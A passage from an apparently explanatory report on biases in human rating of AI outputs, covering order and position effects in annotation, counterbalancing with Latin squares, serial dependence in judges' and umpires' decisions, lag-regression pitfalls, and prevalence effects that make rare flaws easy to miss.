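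The two arrangements also gave raters an incentive to choose different answers. A rater could finish a tweet by answering "yes" when the hate speech question came first, but by answering "no" when the offensive language question came first. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Position*, describe how survey respondents learn to give whichever answer avoids a follow-up question, a habit called motivated misreporting. A rater in a hurry would report more hate speech in the first arrangement and give more tweets neither label in the second, and the results showed both effects. About 18% of tweets got neither label when hate speech came first, compared with 27% when offensive language came first and 19% on the single screen. The form for checking AI-suggested emissions figures created the same kind of incentive.

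Kern and colleagues removed this complication by having every rater answer both questions about every tweet. They divided 3,000 tweets into batches of 50 and randomly assigned raters to one of five screen designs. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) later used the same data in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* to see whether labels changed over the course of a batch. The table gives the overall share of tweets flagged in each design and the change from the first tweet to the fiftieth implied by the fitted slopes. Asterisks mark statistically significant slopes.

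| Design | Hate speech | Change over batch (points) | Offensive language | Change over batch (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen | 26.8% | −1.9 | 51.6% | −5.9* |
| B: two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | −1.5 | 58.8% | −5.3* |
| C: two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | −3.4* | 58.5% | −6.8* |
| D: all tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | −1.5 | 54.4% | −0.8 |
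| E: all tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | −5.8* | 59.0% | −3.2 |

Designs B and C differ only in which question came first. Raters flagged hate speech in 29.6% of tweets when the hate speech question came first and 28.2% when it came second, a gap of 1.4 points compared with 7.3 in the earlier experiment. Order made almost no difference for offensive language. The two experiments used different selections of tweets, so the comparison is rough, but the follow-up rule probably caused most of the earlier gap.

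Order mattered more when raters went through the whole batch twice. In designs D and E, raters applied each label less often when it came in the second pass, by 1.7 points for hate speech and 4.6 points for offensive language. Kern and colleagues suggest that raters were tired by then. Raters had also read every tweet already, so the language may have become less shocking.

The single screen produced the fewest flags of either kind. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter argue that separate yes/no questions make people consider each label, whereas people looking at a list tend to tick one or two reasonable options and stop. They note that yes/no questions also encourage acquiescence, which would raise the number of flags. Nobody knows the correct label for these tweets, so the extra 7 points of offensive-language flags in design B could be false alarms or offensive tweets that raters in design A missed.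 A company that replaces a checklist of errors with separate questions can expect more reported errors, but the reports won't necessarily be more accurate.

### Fifty tweets in a row

The analysis by Beck and colleagues covers 908 raters and 44,550 annotations. They fitted a straight line to the chance that a rater flags a tweet:

chance of a flag = *a* + *b* × position in the batch

The slope *b* was −0.00057 for hate speech and −0.00090 for offensive language. The fiftieth tweet was therefore less likely than the first to be labeled hate speech, by about 2.8 percentage points, or offensive language, by about 4.5. Raters flagged about 30% of tweets as hate speech overall, so by the end of the batch they were flagging roughly one-eleventh fewer. The slopes barely changed when Beck and colleagues controlled for the rater, the batch or the screen design.

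The researchers suggest fatigue or boredom as the cause, but the experiment can't confirm it. The tweets in a batch were in random order, but all 15 people who labeled the batch saw the same order. Each tweet therefore appeared in the same position and after the same tweets for everyone, so the researchers couldn't separate fatigue from the effect of the preceding tweets.

Later tweets may also just have been milder. Beck and colleagues mention a failure of randomization as a possible cause of the slopes, but even successful randomization leaves room for chance, because each of the 3,000 tweets appeared in only one position. Suppose that the share of raters who flag a tweet varies between tweets with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. Positions 1 to 50 have a standard deviation of 14.4, so differences between the tweets alone would give the slope a standard error of

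0.30 / (14.4 × √3,000) ≈ 0.0004

The published standard errors are 0.00015 and 0.00016, about what one gets by treating all 44,550 annotations as independent. If the assumed 30 points is roughly right, the hate speech slope could easily be due to chance, and the offensive language slope is only just too steep to be explained that way. The five designs also all used the same tweets in the same order, so they don't count as five separate confirmations.

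If the decline in flags is real, simple acquiescence doesn't explain it. In four of the five designs a flag was a "yes" answer, so a constant tendency to say yes would have kept the flag rate level, and one that grew with fatigue would have raised it. Drifting toward the most common answer doesn't explain the decline either, because flags for offensive language declined the most even though they made up more than half of the answers about it in every design.

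Fatigue could still reduce flagging if it makes raters stop looking for problems, but the results fit this only partly. In design D, raters reached the question about offensive language after 50 earlier judgments, and their flag rate hardly fell from then on. However, it was already lower than in design E, so fatigue may have had its effect before the second pass began.

If raters of AI outputs flagged fewer problems over time, they would miss more flaws, unless the flags they stopped giving were false alarms. On a form that asks "Is this correct?", tired raters would approve more outputs whether they were acquiescing or had stopped looking. The tweet questions asked about a problem, so raters who acquiesced would have flagged more tweets, while those who stopped looking would have flagged fewer.

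The content of earlier tweets may matter more than their number. In preliminary results from the 20-tweet experiment, Eckman, Beck and colleagues report that raters labeled 51% of a middle group of tweets as hate speech after seeing less hateful ones, but only 33% after seeing more hateful ones. This 18-point contrast effect is several times the decline across a batch of 50 tweets. It also goes against the idea that raters overlook a flaw after a run of good items, because they judged the middle tweets more harshly after mild ones.

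*Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts, 2025) reports a similar experience from one rater, who scored texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). After several subjective texts in a row, the rater felt they had started looking for signs of objectivity and had scored the next texts as more objective than they otherwise would have. This is only one person's impression, but it suggests how contrast could arise.

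Raters' behavior also changes from batch to batch. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labeled the sentiment of tweets in successive batches. The median time between labels fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, and all three gave longer runs of the same label over time. The longer runs could reflect less attention, but the raters spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about, so speed alone is a poor sign of careless work.

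### First response or second response

When raters compare two responses, counting how often they choose each position can reveal a habit of favoring one only if the better responses appear equally often in both. In *PerSo* (2026), a test in which people and models chose between two persuaders, most of the correct answers shown to the human raters were in the second position, so a rater who mostly chose the second option may simply have been right.

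*HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset for training reward models in which raters preferred Response 2 in 41.6% of tasks and Response 1 in 36.5%. The raters may have favored whatever they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The raters had also scored each response for helpfulness, and Response 2 got the higher score in 39.3% of tasks, against 33.9% for Response 1. A real difference in quality would explain both gaps, but so would a preference for the second position, since the same people gave the scores with both responses in front of them.

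Placing the responses at random removes the difference in quality between the two sides. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), which used random placement, people chose the second response almost exactly half the time. All three language models that judged the same pairs favored the second response, one of them in more than 60% of cases. The even split among people means they had no shared preference for a side. Some may still have favored the first response and others the second, which would add noise to the data without changing the overall split.

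A stricter test is to show the same pair again with the sides swapped. Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) did this in *PARIKSHA* for 10% of their comparisons of chatbot answers in ten Indian languages. On average, more than 90% of the human verdicts stayed the same, and the raters leaned towards neither side. Individual raters may have been less consistent, because each verdict combined three people's votes and two careful raters could outvote one who habitually favoured one side. Raters could also call a tie, and two ties count as a consistent verdict.

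Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, report more side preference, but not clearly. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 questions, some with deliberate errors, and had raters judge every pair in both orders. They describe the 377 crowd workers as almost unbiased in the introduction, but report a notable preference for the first answer in the analysis. The 20 expert raters favored the second answer, but they judged only 200 comparisons, so few that a split of 56 to 44 could easily happen by chance.

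People seem to have a small side preference at most. The largest clear gap, the 5 points that Wang and colleagues found, may partly or entirely reflect better second responses. Swapping the sides is still worthwhile because it takes almost no effort.

### Randomization and counterbalancing

Pollsters usually deal with order effects by varying the order. CBS News describes rotating questions about candidates as the safest way to minimize these effects. A company collecting AI ratings can vary the order in two ways.

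To randomize, an annotation project draws a new random order of the outputs for each rater and records each output's position, so that it can later check whether flags became rarer further into the order. Giving every rater the same random order, as in the tweet batches, isn't enough.

Counterbalancing means planning the orders so that each output appears equally often in each position. The usual tool is a Latin square, a grid in which every item appears once in each row and once in each column. For four outputs, the first row can be A, B, D, C. Each later row is made by replacing every letter in the row above with the next one in the alphabet, with D becoming A.

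| Group of raters | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | D | C |
| 2 | B | C | A | D |
| 3 | C | D | B | A |
| 4 | D | A | C | B |

The company then randomly assigns a quarter of its raters to each row. In this square, each output also comes directly after every other output exactly once. A simpler square (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC) would balance the positions but put B directly after A in three of the four rows. If A were so good that it made the next output look poor, B's ratings would fall more than the others'.

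Suppose each of the four outputs contains an equally obvious error, and raters miss 10% of errors in first position, 20% in second, 30% in third and 40% in fourth. If one model wrote A and B, another wrote C and D, and everyone sees the order A, B, C, D, raters would catch 85% of the first model's errors and 65% of the second model's. The first model would look worse, although the two are equally bad. With the Latin square, each output appears in each position a quarter of the time, so raters miss each error 25% of the time and the models look equally bad.

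The average miss rate is 25% in both cases. Counterbalancing spreads the misses evenly over the outputs but doesn't prevent any, and raters still miss 40% of errors in the fourth output they see. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter likewise note that randomization doesn't remove order effects but keeps a single order from affecting every rater in the same way. This is enough for comparing two models, but it does little for a code review or an approval prompt, where one person usually sees each item once and nobody else's answer can make up for a miss.

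Averaging over question orders does not recover a true opinion either. If half the respondents in the 1948 survey had answered each question first, the combined figure for admitting Communist reporters would have been 55%, midway between 37% and 73%, which was not the level of support in either group. The abortion questions show another difficulty, because order had a large effect on only one of them. Asking about a birth defect first lowered support for the other ground by 12.6 points, while the reverse order changed support for abortion after a birth defect by only 1 point. Rotating the questions would have lowered support for the other ground by about 6 points and left support after a birth defect almost unchanged, so the gap between them would still have been too wide.

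Comparisons between groups of items are safer than overall rates. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes a study in which two people marked phrases in research papers as annoying. One of them marked 5.6% of the items from 2026 papers in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which was labeled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. The items were in random order, so the change affected older and newer papers alike and would not have distorted a comparison between them much. However, an estimate of how many phrases are annoying would depend heavily on the day they were labeled.

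Randomization balances positions only on average, so it can leave them uneven when few raters see each output. If three raters each get their own random order, an output has a 1 in 27 chance of landing in the last third of the batch for all three. In a batch of 50, that will happen to about two outputs on average. Dividing the batch into thirds and rotating their order across the three raters ensures that each output appears once in the early, middle and late part, and still allows shuffling within each third.

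Random order is also incompatible with active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the next item by how much it would improve the model. If the algorithm picks many borderline cases in a row, raters may judge them differently than they would in a mixed batch.

### When to keep the natural order

Shuffling can remove information that a rater needs. Jaiswal, Aldeneh and colleagues (2019) tested this in *MuSE-ing on the Impact of Utterance Ordering on Crowdsourced Emotion Annotations*, using recordings of 28 people talking about topics such as an embarrassing moment or their greatest accomplishment. They cut the recordings into 2,574 clips of about 12 seconds. Crowd workers rated how calm or excited, and how negative or positive, the speaker sounded in each clip. Some workers heard clips from different speakers in random order, while others heard all the clips from one answer in their original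 order.

Workers' ratings were closer to the speakers' own ratings of their emotions when the clips were in natural order than when they were in random order. The average difference was 3% to 8% smaller, depending on the scale and on whether the speaker was under exam stress. But workers agreed with each other slightly more when the clips were in random order, so anyone judging the two methods by agreement alone would have chosen the one that matched the speakers less well.

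The advantage of natural order may be smaller than it looks. Speakers rated their emotions once, after finishing a whole answer. Workers who heard an answer in order may have formed an impression of the whole and applied it to every clip. That would bring their ratings closer to the speaker's single rating even if they judged the individual clips no better.

AI outputs should stay in their original order when raters can't judge an item without seeing what came before it. A reply in a conversation may be correct only because of something the user said earlier. An agent's command to delete a folder may be harmless if the previous command copied the folder, and disastrous otherwise. Raters can judge answers to unrelated requests separately, so it is better to shuffle them.

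Many tasks need a fixed order within each item and a random order across items. Jaiswal and colleagues kept the clips within each answer in order but presented the answers in random order, and a company could do the same with conversations or agent sessions. The order within each session would still be fixed, as it was in the tweet batches. If reviewers flag fewer actions near the end of long sessions, the company can't tell from those records whether the reviewers were tired, the earlier actions had reassured them, or the later actions were safer.

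## Studies of how one judgment pulls on the next

A rater who has just approved one output may be more likely to approve the next, whatever its quality. Experiments on vision and hearing mostly find that judgments shift toward the previous one in this way. Studies of judges, loan officers and baseball umpires find the opposite, a slight tendency to reverse the last decision. Both effects are usually small, and some common ways of analyzing rating data can make either one appear when it isn't there.

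### The weighted-average model

The simplest model of momentum treats an answer as a blend of the current item and the one before it:

*R* = *w* · *X*(previous) + (1 − *w*) · *X*(current)

Here *X* is the score an item deserves, *R* is the score the rater gives, and *w* is the weight of the previous item. Suppose a rater sees a response that deserves 5 out of 5, then one that deserves 3. If *w* is 0.1, the second response gets 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.2.

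In this model, a run of good outputs distorts the next rating no more than a single good output does. A response that deserves 3 gets 3.2 whether it follows one response that deserves 5 or ten of them. A longer run would distort the rating more only if the weight grew during the run.

Alexi, Cleary and colleagues (2018), in *Past visual experiences weigh in on body size estimation*, tested a version in which the weight varies. They showed 103 young women a series of pictures of bodies in seven sizes, and the women marked each body's size on a line. Their answers leaned towards the size of the previous body. For an ideal observer, the weight would be

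*w* = σ² / (2σ² + *d*²)

where σ is the random spread in a person's judgments and *d* is the difference between the two items. When neighboring items are similar, blending them averages out some random error. When they are very different, the previous item is a poor guide and gets little weight.

A rater with a σ of 0.5 on a five-point scale who has just seen a response that deserved 5 would give about 4.17 to a response that deserves 4 and about 2.08 to one that deserves 2. The pull would therefore hide subtle flaws more than glaring ones, and it would be stronger for raters whose judgments are less precise.

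The data support the prediction about precision, since the women with noisier judgments also showed a stronger pull (a correlation of 0.61). They fit the prediction about distance less well. For the average σ of 0.35 sizes, the formula predicts the strongest pull at a difference of about half a size, but the measured pull was strongest at two sizes.

### The previous item or the previous answer

The model blends in the previous item, but the pull could instead come from the rater's previous answer. The two are hard to separate because people's answers are usually close to the truth. Gallagher and Benton (2024) separated them in *Characterizing serial dependence as an attraction to prior response* by using people's mistakes. Sixteen people each saw 500 tilted patterns and reproduced the tilt by rotating a pair of dots. Whenever someone's answer was wrong by 10° to 30°, the program set the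 next pattern's tilt halfway between the previous pattern's tilt and the previous answer, so the two would pull in opposite directions.

People's answers leaned towards their previous answers. Typical errors differed by 2.42° depending on which side the previous answer was on. The bias relative to the previous pattern was −7.13°, but Gallagher and Benton warn against reading this as strong repulsion, because on these trials moving towards the previous answer also means moving away from the previous pattern. On ordinary trials, where the pattern and the answer mostly agreed, people leaned towards both.

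If a rater's previous answer, rather than the previous output itself, influences the next judgment, then wrongly approving a flawed output would encourage another approval as much as rightly approving a good one. Zhang and Alais (2020), in *Individual difference in serial dependence results from opposite influences of perceptual choices*, asked people which of two ways a faint pattern was tilted and found that the previous choice had the same influence whether it was right or wrong.

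Rating attractiveness is closer to judging a chatbot's answers, since it depends on taste as well as perception. In *Sequential biases on subjective judgments* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2018), 25 female students rated 80 male faces twice each on a scale from 1 to 8. The researchers used other people's average ratings as a measure of each face's attractiveness. A higher previous rating raised the next one (standardized coefficient 0.21), while a more attractive previous face lowered it (−0.11). Ratings of ringtones produced similar coefficients, 0.17 and −0.09.

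These two effects almost cancel out. The average coefficients, in points on the scale, were 0.213 for the previous rating and −0.226 for the previous face's attractiveness. Participants rated a face about 1.09 points higher for each additional point of attractiveness. That higher rating would raise the next face's score by 0.23 points, while contrast would lower it by 0.23 points, so the attractiveness of one face made little difference overall to the score of the next. Overrating a face by two points, however, would add about 0.4 points to the next face's score.

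In another experiment, Huang and colleagues showed participants each face's average rating immediately after they rated it. The coefficients were then 0.14 for the previous rating and −0.07 for the previous face. Feedback appears to have weakened both the assimilation and the contrast. Huang and colleagues conclude that it eliminated the contrast, but the remaining contrast was still just statistically significant (*p* = 0.047). A rating company could rarely use this remedy, because it doesn't know the right answer for most of the outputs its raters judge.

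Part of the assimilation may come from the hand movement used to respond. The coefficient for the previous rating was 0.21 when participants pressed a key and 0.16 when they said their ratings aloud, a difference that narrowly missed significance. Zhang and Alais separated judgments from movements by randomly changing which mouse button meant which answer. Participants tended to repeat their previous judgment but switch buttons.

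On a normal form, where "approve" is always in the same place, those two tendencies work against each other. The balance seems to vary between people. Of 29 people who used fixed buttons, 10 tended to repeat their last answer, 7 tended to reverse it and 12 did neither. The average effect was close to zero, so a company that looked only at its raters' average could miss strong habits in both directions.

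### How large the pull is

Jones, Moore and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, asked 30 people which of two identical tones was higher or louder. The previous answer, together with whether the program had marked it correct, explained 3.3% of the variation in the next answer. They cite an earlier study of loudness judgments that found 2.9%.

Three percent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.18. If two answers are equally common, a person with that correlation repeats the last answer 59% of the time instead of 50%. However, people had no evidence on which to judge the tones, so a rater with real evidence might be less affected.

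People tended to repeat answers that the program had marked correct and to switch after ones it had marked wrong. The tendency to repeat also grew over runs of up to three identical correct answers, which is stronger evidence of momentum than a pull from the last answer alone would be. In a further experiment with tones that really differed, the amount it grew with each answer fell by about two-thirds with practice. In both experiments, people were told after every answer whether they had been right, whereas someone who approves an AI output usually gets no feedback.

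### Olympic diving scores

Competition judges score one performance after another, so their records can be used to look for these effects. Kramer (2017), in *Sequential effects in Olympic synchronized diving scores*, analyzed 3,872 scores from the 2012 and 2016 Games. Over whole competitions, each judge's successive scores were positively correlated in all eight events, by 0.04 to 0.29. Divers attempt harder dives in later rounds and score lower on them, so high scores tend to be next to high scores, and low scores next to low ones, even if no dive affects the score of the next. The positive correlations are therefore not clear evidence of assimilation.

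The correlations within single rounds were negative in six events (−0.19 to −0.36) and zero in the other two. Kramer concludes that the judges showed contrast.

The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. A round has only eight dives, so each correlation uses seven pairs of neighboring scores. When one score is above the round's average, the other seven must average below it, so in a sequence this short even a random order would give a correlation of about −1/7, or −0.14. The average across the eight events was only −0.21. The diving order also stays the same from round to round, so if a strong pair happens to dive after a weak one, that affects the correlation in every round and for all 11 judges.

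Kramer also cites two studies of gymnastics: one found assimilation at the 2004 Olympics, and the other found no effect at the 2009 world championships. Studies of sports scores have not established whether one score affects the next, or in which direction.

### Judges, loan officers and umpires

The best evidence of reversal comes from three much larger sets of decisions. In *Decision-Making under the Gambler's Fallacy*, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2014) studied 150,357 asylum decisions by 357 US immigration judges, loan reviews by experienced officers in India, and umpires' calls in Major League Baseball. The table shows how much the chance of a "yes" (asylum, a loan or a called strike) changed when the previous decision was a "yes". The asylum figures come from the 2014 paper, and the loan and baseball figures come from tables that Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2015) presented under the same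 title.

| Decisions | Change after a "yes" (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Asylum, all cases | −0.5 |
| Asylum, similar cases on the same day, excluding extreme judges | −3.3 |
| Loans, same pay for approving good and bad loans | −8.1 |
| Loans, no pay for approving bad ones | −0.7 |
| Loans, penalty for approving bad ones | +1.0 |
| Pitches, all consecutive calls | −1.5 |
| Pitches, close calls | −3.5 |
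| Pitches, obvious calls | −0.2 |

Immigration courts assign cases to judges at random, and the judges hear them in order of arrival, so the merits of a case should have little to do with the judge's previous decision. Judges granted asylum in 29% of cases. Across all cases, the tendency to decide the opposite way from the previous case was not quite significant at the usual 5% level. It was clearer when the two cases were alike and came on the same day, and close to zero when they came on different days.

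The loan officers reviewed six old applications per session in random order. Those who earned the same for approving a good or a bad loan were 8 percentage points less likely to approve an application if they had just approved another. Among officers whose approval rates were closer to half, the drop was 22.5 percentage points. When approving a bad loan earned officers nothing or cost them money, the effect disappeared overall, but some of it remained among those with approval rates closer to half. The effect was also smaller among officers who spent longer on an application.

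In baseball, the decisions can be checked because cameras record where each pitch went. When a batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike if it passed through a set zone and a ball if it didn't. Chicago Booth Review's *CBR Briefing #46* puts the number of called pitches studied at 1.5 million, from 2008 to 2012. Umpires tended to err in the opposite direction from their previous call, and the effect was about 15 times as large for close calls as for obvious ones. They reversed more after a correct call (1.8 points) than after an incorrect one (0.7 points), so they don't seem to have been making up for earlier mistakes.

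Longer runs of the same decision seem to add little to the effect. Compared with after two denials, judges were 5.5 percentage points less likely to grant asylum after two grants and 3.7 points less likely after a denial followed by a grant. The second grant added 1.8 points, no more than the uncertainty in the estimates. For umpires, the corresponding figures were 2.1 and 1.9 points. Most of the reversal came from the last decision, and these comparisons provide little evidence about what happens after ten in a row.

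### Why ten approvals might make a rater suspicious

Chen and colleagues attribute the reversals to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that after a run of one outcome the other is due. Their model, adapted from one by the economist Matthew Rabin, describes a person who imagines cases as balls drawn from a small urn and not put back. The person combines this expectation with the evidence in each case. Clear evidence outweighs the expectation, which explains why umpires hardly reversed on obvious pitches.

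Suppose a rater knows that about one output in ten is flawed and imagines that every 20 outputs contain exactly two flaws. After ten good outputs, the rater expects both flaws among the remaining ten. The rater therefore puts the chance that the eleventh is flawed at 20%, twice the true rate, and will be more willing to flag it if it looks doubtful. After a run of good outputs, such a rater would miss fewer flaws but raise more false alarms.

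This is a fallacy only if each output's quality is independent of the others. If the company put exactly two flawed outputs in every batch of 20, the rater is right. The loan experiment had this design, with four good loans and two bad ones in every session. The probability that the next loan was good was 3/5 after a good loan and 4/5 after a bad one. An officer who judged every loan correctly would have been 20 percentage points less likely to approve a loan after approving one than after rejecting one, without committing any fallacy.

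Chen and colleagues reply that nobody told the officers about the design. If the officers had worked it out, those with more to gain from accuracy should have reversed more, but they reversed less. Controlling for the quality of the current loan also reduced the effect only from 8.1 to 7.1 points.

Contrast could also cause reversals. If so, a stronger previous case should lower the chance of a "yes" even when the previous decision is held constant. The loan and asylum data showed no such effect. However, Chen, Moskowitz and Shue (2016) say in the abstract of a later version of the paper that they cannot completely rule out contrast.

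A run of good outputs can also reasonably make a rater less suspicious. Suppose a rater thinks a new model's flaw rate is equally likely to be 2% or 20%, which gives an expected rate of 11%. Ten good outputs in a row are much more likely if the true rate is 2%, so the expected rate falls to about 4%, and the rater has good reason to demand more evidence before flagging the next output. People can take this inference too far, an error known as the hot-hand fallacy. Chen and colleagues note that this error is more likely when people don't know the underlying rate and after longer runs, though they found no strong sign of it in their data.

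The people in those data had long experience of how often the answer was "yes". Someone reviewing a new AI model lacks that experience and may be more likely to grow trusting than suspicious. Reversal was also close to zero among judges who granted asylum in fewer than 20% or more than 80% of similar cases. A reviewer who approves 95% of outputs resembles the lenient judges, so the gambler's fallacy may offer little protection where long runs of good outputs are most common.

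### Finding the effect in rating records

A company can look for these effects in its own records with a lag regression, which predicts each answer partly from the one before:

*A*(*t*) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*A*(*t* − 1) + *b*₂*Q*(*t*) + *b*₃*Q*(*t* − 1) + *b*₄*L* + error

*A* is 1 if the rater approved the output and 0 if not. *Q* is the output's quality, measured by an independent check, and *L* is the rater's general leniency. Raters tend to repeat their last answer if *b*₁ is positive and to reverse it if *b*₁ is negative. The umpires' 1.5 percentage points correspond to a *b*₁ of −0.015. The coefficient *b*₃ measures any separate effect of the previous output itself.

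Detecting effects of this size takes a lot of data. With *n* judgments, the standard error of *b*₁ is roughly 1/√*n*. The company would need about 35,000 judgments for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 1.5 points, and about 1,200 for an effect of 8 points.

An analysis that ignores differences in raters' leniency can make one judgment appear to influence the next when it doesn't. Suppose one rater approves 90% of outputs and another approves 60%, and neither is influenced by previous answers. If they judge equally many outputs and the company pools their records, the approval rate is 78% after an approval and 66% after a rejection. The 12-point gap arises because an approval is more likely to have come from the lenient rater, who will probably approve the next output too.

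Solving this by comparing each answer with that rater's own average creates false reversal in short sessions, for the same reason as in the diving rounds. With ten outputs per rater, *b*₁ would be about −0.11 even if the answers were independent. Chen and colleagues avoided this by controlling for a judge's recent grants and for the judge's grant rate in similar cases, leaving out the current decision. For loan officers, they could use decisions from other sessions, which is probably the best option for a company whose raters work regularly.

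### When a rater's leniency drifts

A measure of general leniency doesn't help if leniency changes during the session. A single rater who approves 90% of outputs in the first half and 60% in the second produces the same false 12-point gap as the two raters above. Fatigue or a new reading of the guidelines could cause such a change.

To measure this artefact, Zhang and Alais divided each person's trials into 30 blocks, shuffled the order within every block and recalculated the effect of the previous choice. Shuffling removes any real influence of one trial on the next but keeps each block's overall leaning. They repeated the shuffle 1,000 times, took the average as the false part of the effect and subtracted it from the original figure. The false part was larger for people whose leaning varied more between blocks, with a correlation of 0.98.

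Suppose the rater whose leniency dropped halfway shows a gap of 15 points in the real order. If shuffling within each half gives an average gap of 12 points, only 3 points could be momentum. Shuffling the whole session would mix the lenient and strict halves and reduce the gap to about zero, so all 15 points would look like momentum. The blocks therefore have to be short enough for leniency to stay roughly constant within them. Short blocks also produce some false reversal, but the shuffled data contain the same amount, so subtracting the shuffled gap removes it.

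Shuffling can't correct for outputs that arrived in clusters of similar quality. If five good answers came from one easy conversation and five bad ones from a hard conversation, approvals will follow approvals because the answers are good. Shuffling breaks up the clusters, so the difference between the original and shuffled orders looks like momentum. To avoid this, the company needs a good measure of each output's quality, or it needs to present the outputs in random order from the start.

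If each answer influences the next, an output can affect later answers indirectly, so the output two places back may seem to have an effect of its own. Esposito, Fornaciai and Gori (2026), in *Investigating the effect of response autocorrelation on n-back analyses of serial dependence*, simulated experiments in which only the previous answer had any influence. Depending on the strength and shape of that influence, up to 65% of the simulations showed a significant effect from two items back. Removing the effect of the previous answer first, then testing the older item on what remained, reduced this to at most 8%. A company that suspects a run of ten good outputs is making its raters less vigilant should check whether the first nine still matter after accounting for the rater's last answer.

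## Laboratory and screening studies of rare flaws

A long run of good outputs usually means that flaws are rare, so the prevalence effect could make reviewers miss a larger share of them even if no judgment influenced the next. In the best-known experiment, from 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for a target in pictures somewhat like airport X-rays. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the pictures contained one, 16% when 10% did and 30% when 1% did, as Kunar (2022) recounts in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*.

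Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons of rare and more common targets from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting a target was stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average, while the change in sensitivity was small (0.13) and not statistically significant. The true shift is probably smaller than 1.8, because shifts were larger in smaller studies. Fewer than half of the roughly 140 eligible comparisons had enough data to include.

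### Cancers missed in ordinary screening

Most people in these experiments are students with little at stake. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) studied specialists at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them from women with cancer, into the screening work of 14 radiologists. They added the cases slowly enough that cancer was present in only about 1% of all cases, up from 0.3%. Each added case went to one radiologist. Later, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in one session of about three hours, knowing it was a study.

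The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the session. In the session, all six readers found seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight. The false alarm rate was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference that could be chance. Applying the signal detection formulas to these averages gives a sensitivity of about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the session, and a criterion of about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the session. So the radiologists seem to have been less willing to report cancer in the clinic, and also somewhat worse at telling cancers from healthy tissue.

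The clinic figure comes from only 50 readings, so the true miss rate there could be between about 19% and 44%. The change of setting is a bigger problem. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients seemed real, so lack of effort probably did not cause the extra misses. But readers in the laboratory session knew that someone would check their answers. A cleaner comparison was hardly possible, since radiologists would notice if half their patients had cancer, and a laboratory session with rare cancers would need thousands of normal mammograms.

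### Three explanations for the extra misses

People may stop searching sooner when they expect to find nothing. Kunar cites a study in which people searching for rare targets made fewer eye movements and more often failed to look at the target. A reviewer of AI outputs might similarly skim the second half of a long answer because the first half was fine.

When targets are rare, people may also look straight at one but demand more evidence before reporting it. A reviewer could notice an odd figure in a summary and let it pass because the figures are nearly always right. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) propose that rarity makes people both stop searching sooner and demand more evidence. In *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, they found that people's criterion and the time they took to answer "absent" changed with how often targets appeared, while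 sensitivity did not.

The third explanation is habit. After pressing the "absent" key a hundred times, people may press it again before they can stop themselves. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) tested this in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* by asking 20 people to find a tool among pictures of other objects. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10% of tools when half the displays contained one, 19% when one in ten did and 31% when one in fifty did. Those with the key missed 4%, 10% and 10% at the same three rates. People without the key also slowed down after missing a rare tool, although nobody had told them about the mistake.

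Fleck and Mitroff conclude that the effect disappears when people can correct themselves. But 10% is still more than twice 4%, and with only ten people in the group, a real difference could easily fail to reach significance. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (Peltier and Becker, 2017) lists two later studies that failed to reproduce the result.

Slips of this kind seem to matter mainly in easy searches. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that the slips explain the extra misses when there are few objects to check but not when the search is difficult. Reviewing a long AI answer is more like a difficult search, while clicking through a hundred routine approval prompts is more like an easy one. However, a correction key wouldn't help with an approval prompt if the agent deletes files as soon as the user clicks.

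### How much of the effect is rational

A rater who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should be more reluctant to flag outputs when flaws are rare. Let *x* be the evidence that an output is flawed. It follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0 for good outputs and *d′* for flawed ones. The likelihood ratio compares how probable a given *x* is for a flawed output and for a good one:

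*L*(*x*) = exp(*d′x* − *d′*²/2)

If a share *p* of outputs is flawed and both kinds of error cost the same, the best rule is to flag an output when

*L*(*x*) ≥ (1 − *p*)/*p*

With one flaw in ten outputs, good outputs are nine times as common as flawed ones. The evidence therefore has to be at least nine times as probable for a flawed output before a flaw becomes the better bet. In terms of the criterion *c*, the rule and its miss rate are

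*c* = ln[(1 − *p*)/*p*] / *d′*

miss rate = Φ(*c* − *d′*/2)

where Φ is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below a value. The table shows the results for a sensitivity of 2.

| Share of outputs flawed | Likelihood ratio needed | Criterion | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 9 | 1.1 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 99 | 2.3 | 90% | 0.05% |

This rater misses 90% of flaws in the last row without being tired, careless or biased. In 1,000 outputs, 100 of them flawed, the best rule produces 54 misses and 16 false alarms. Keeping the criterion from the first row would cut the misses to 16 but raise the false alarms to 143.

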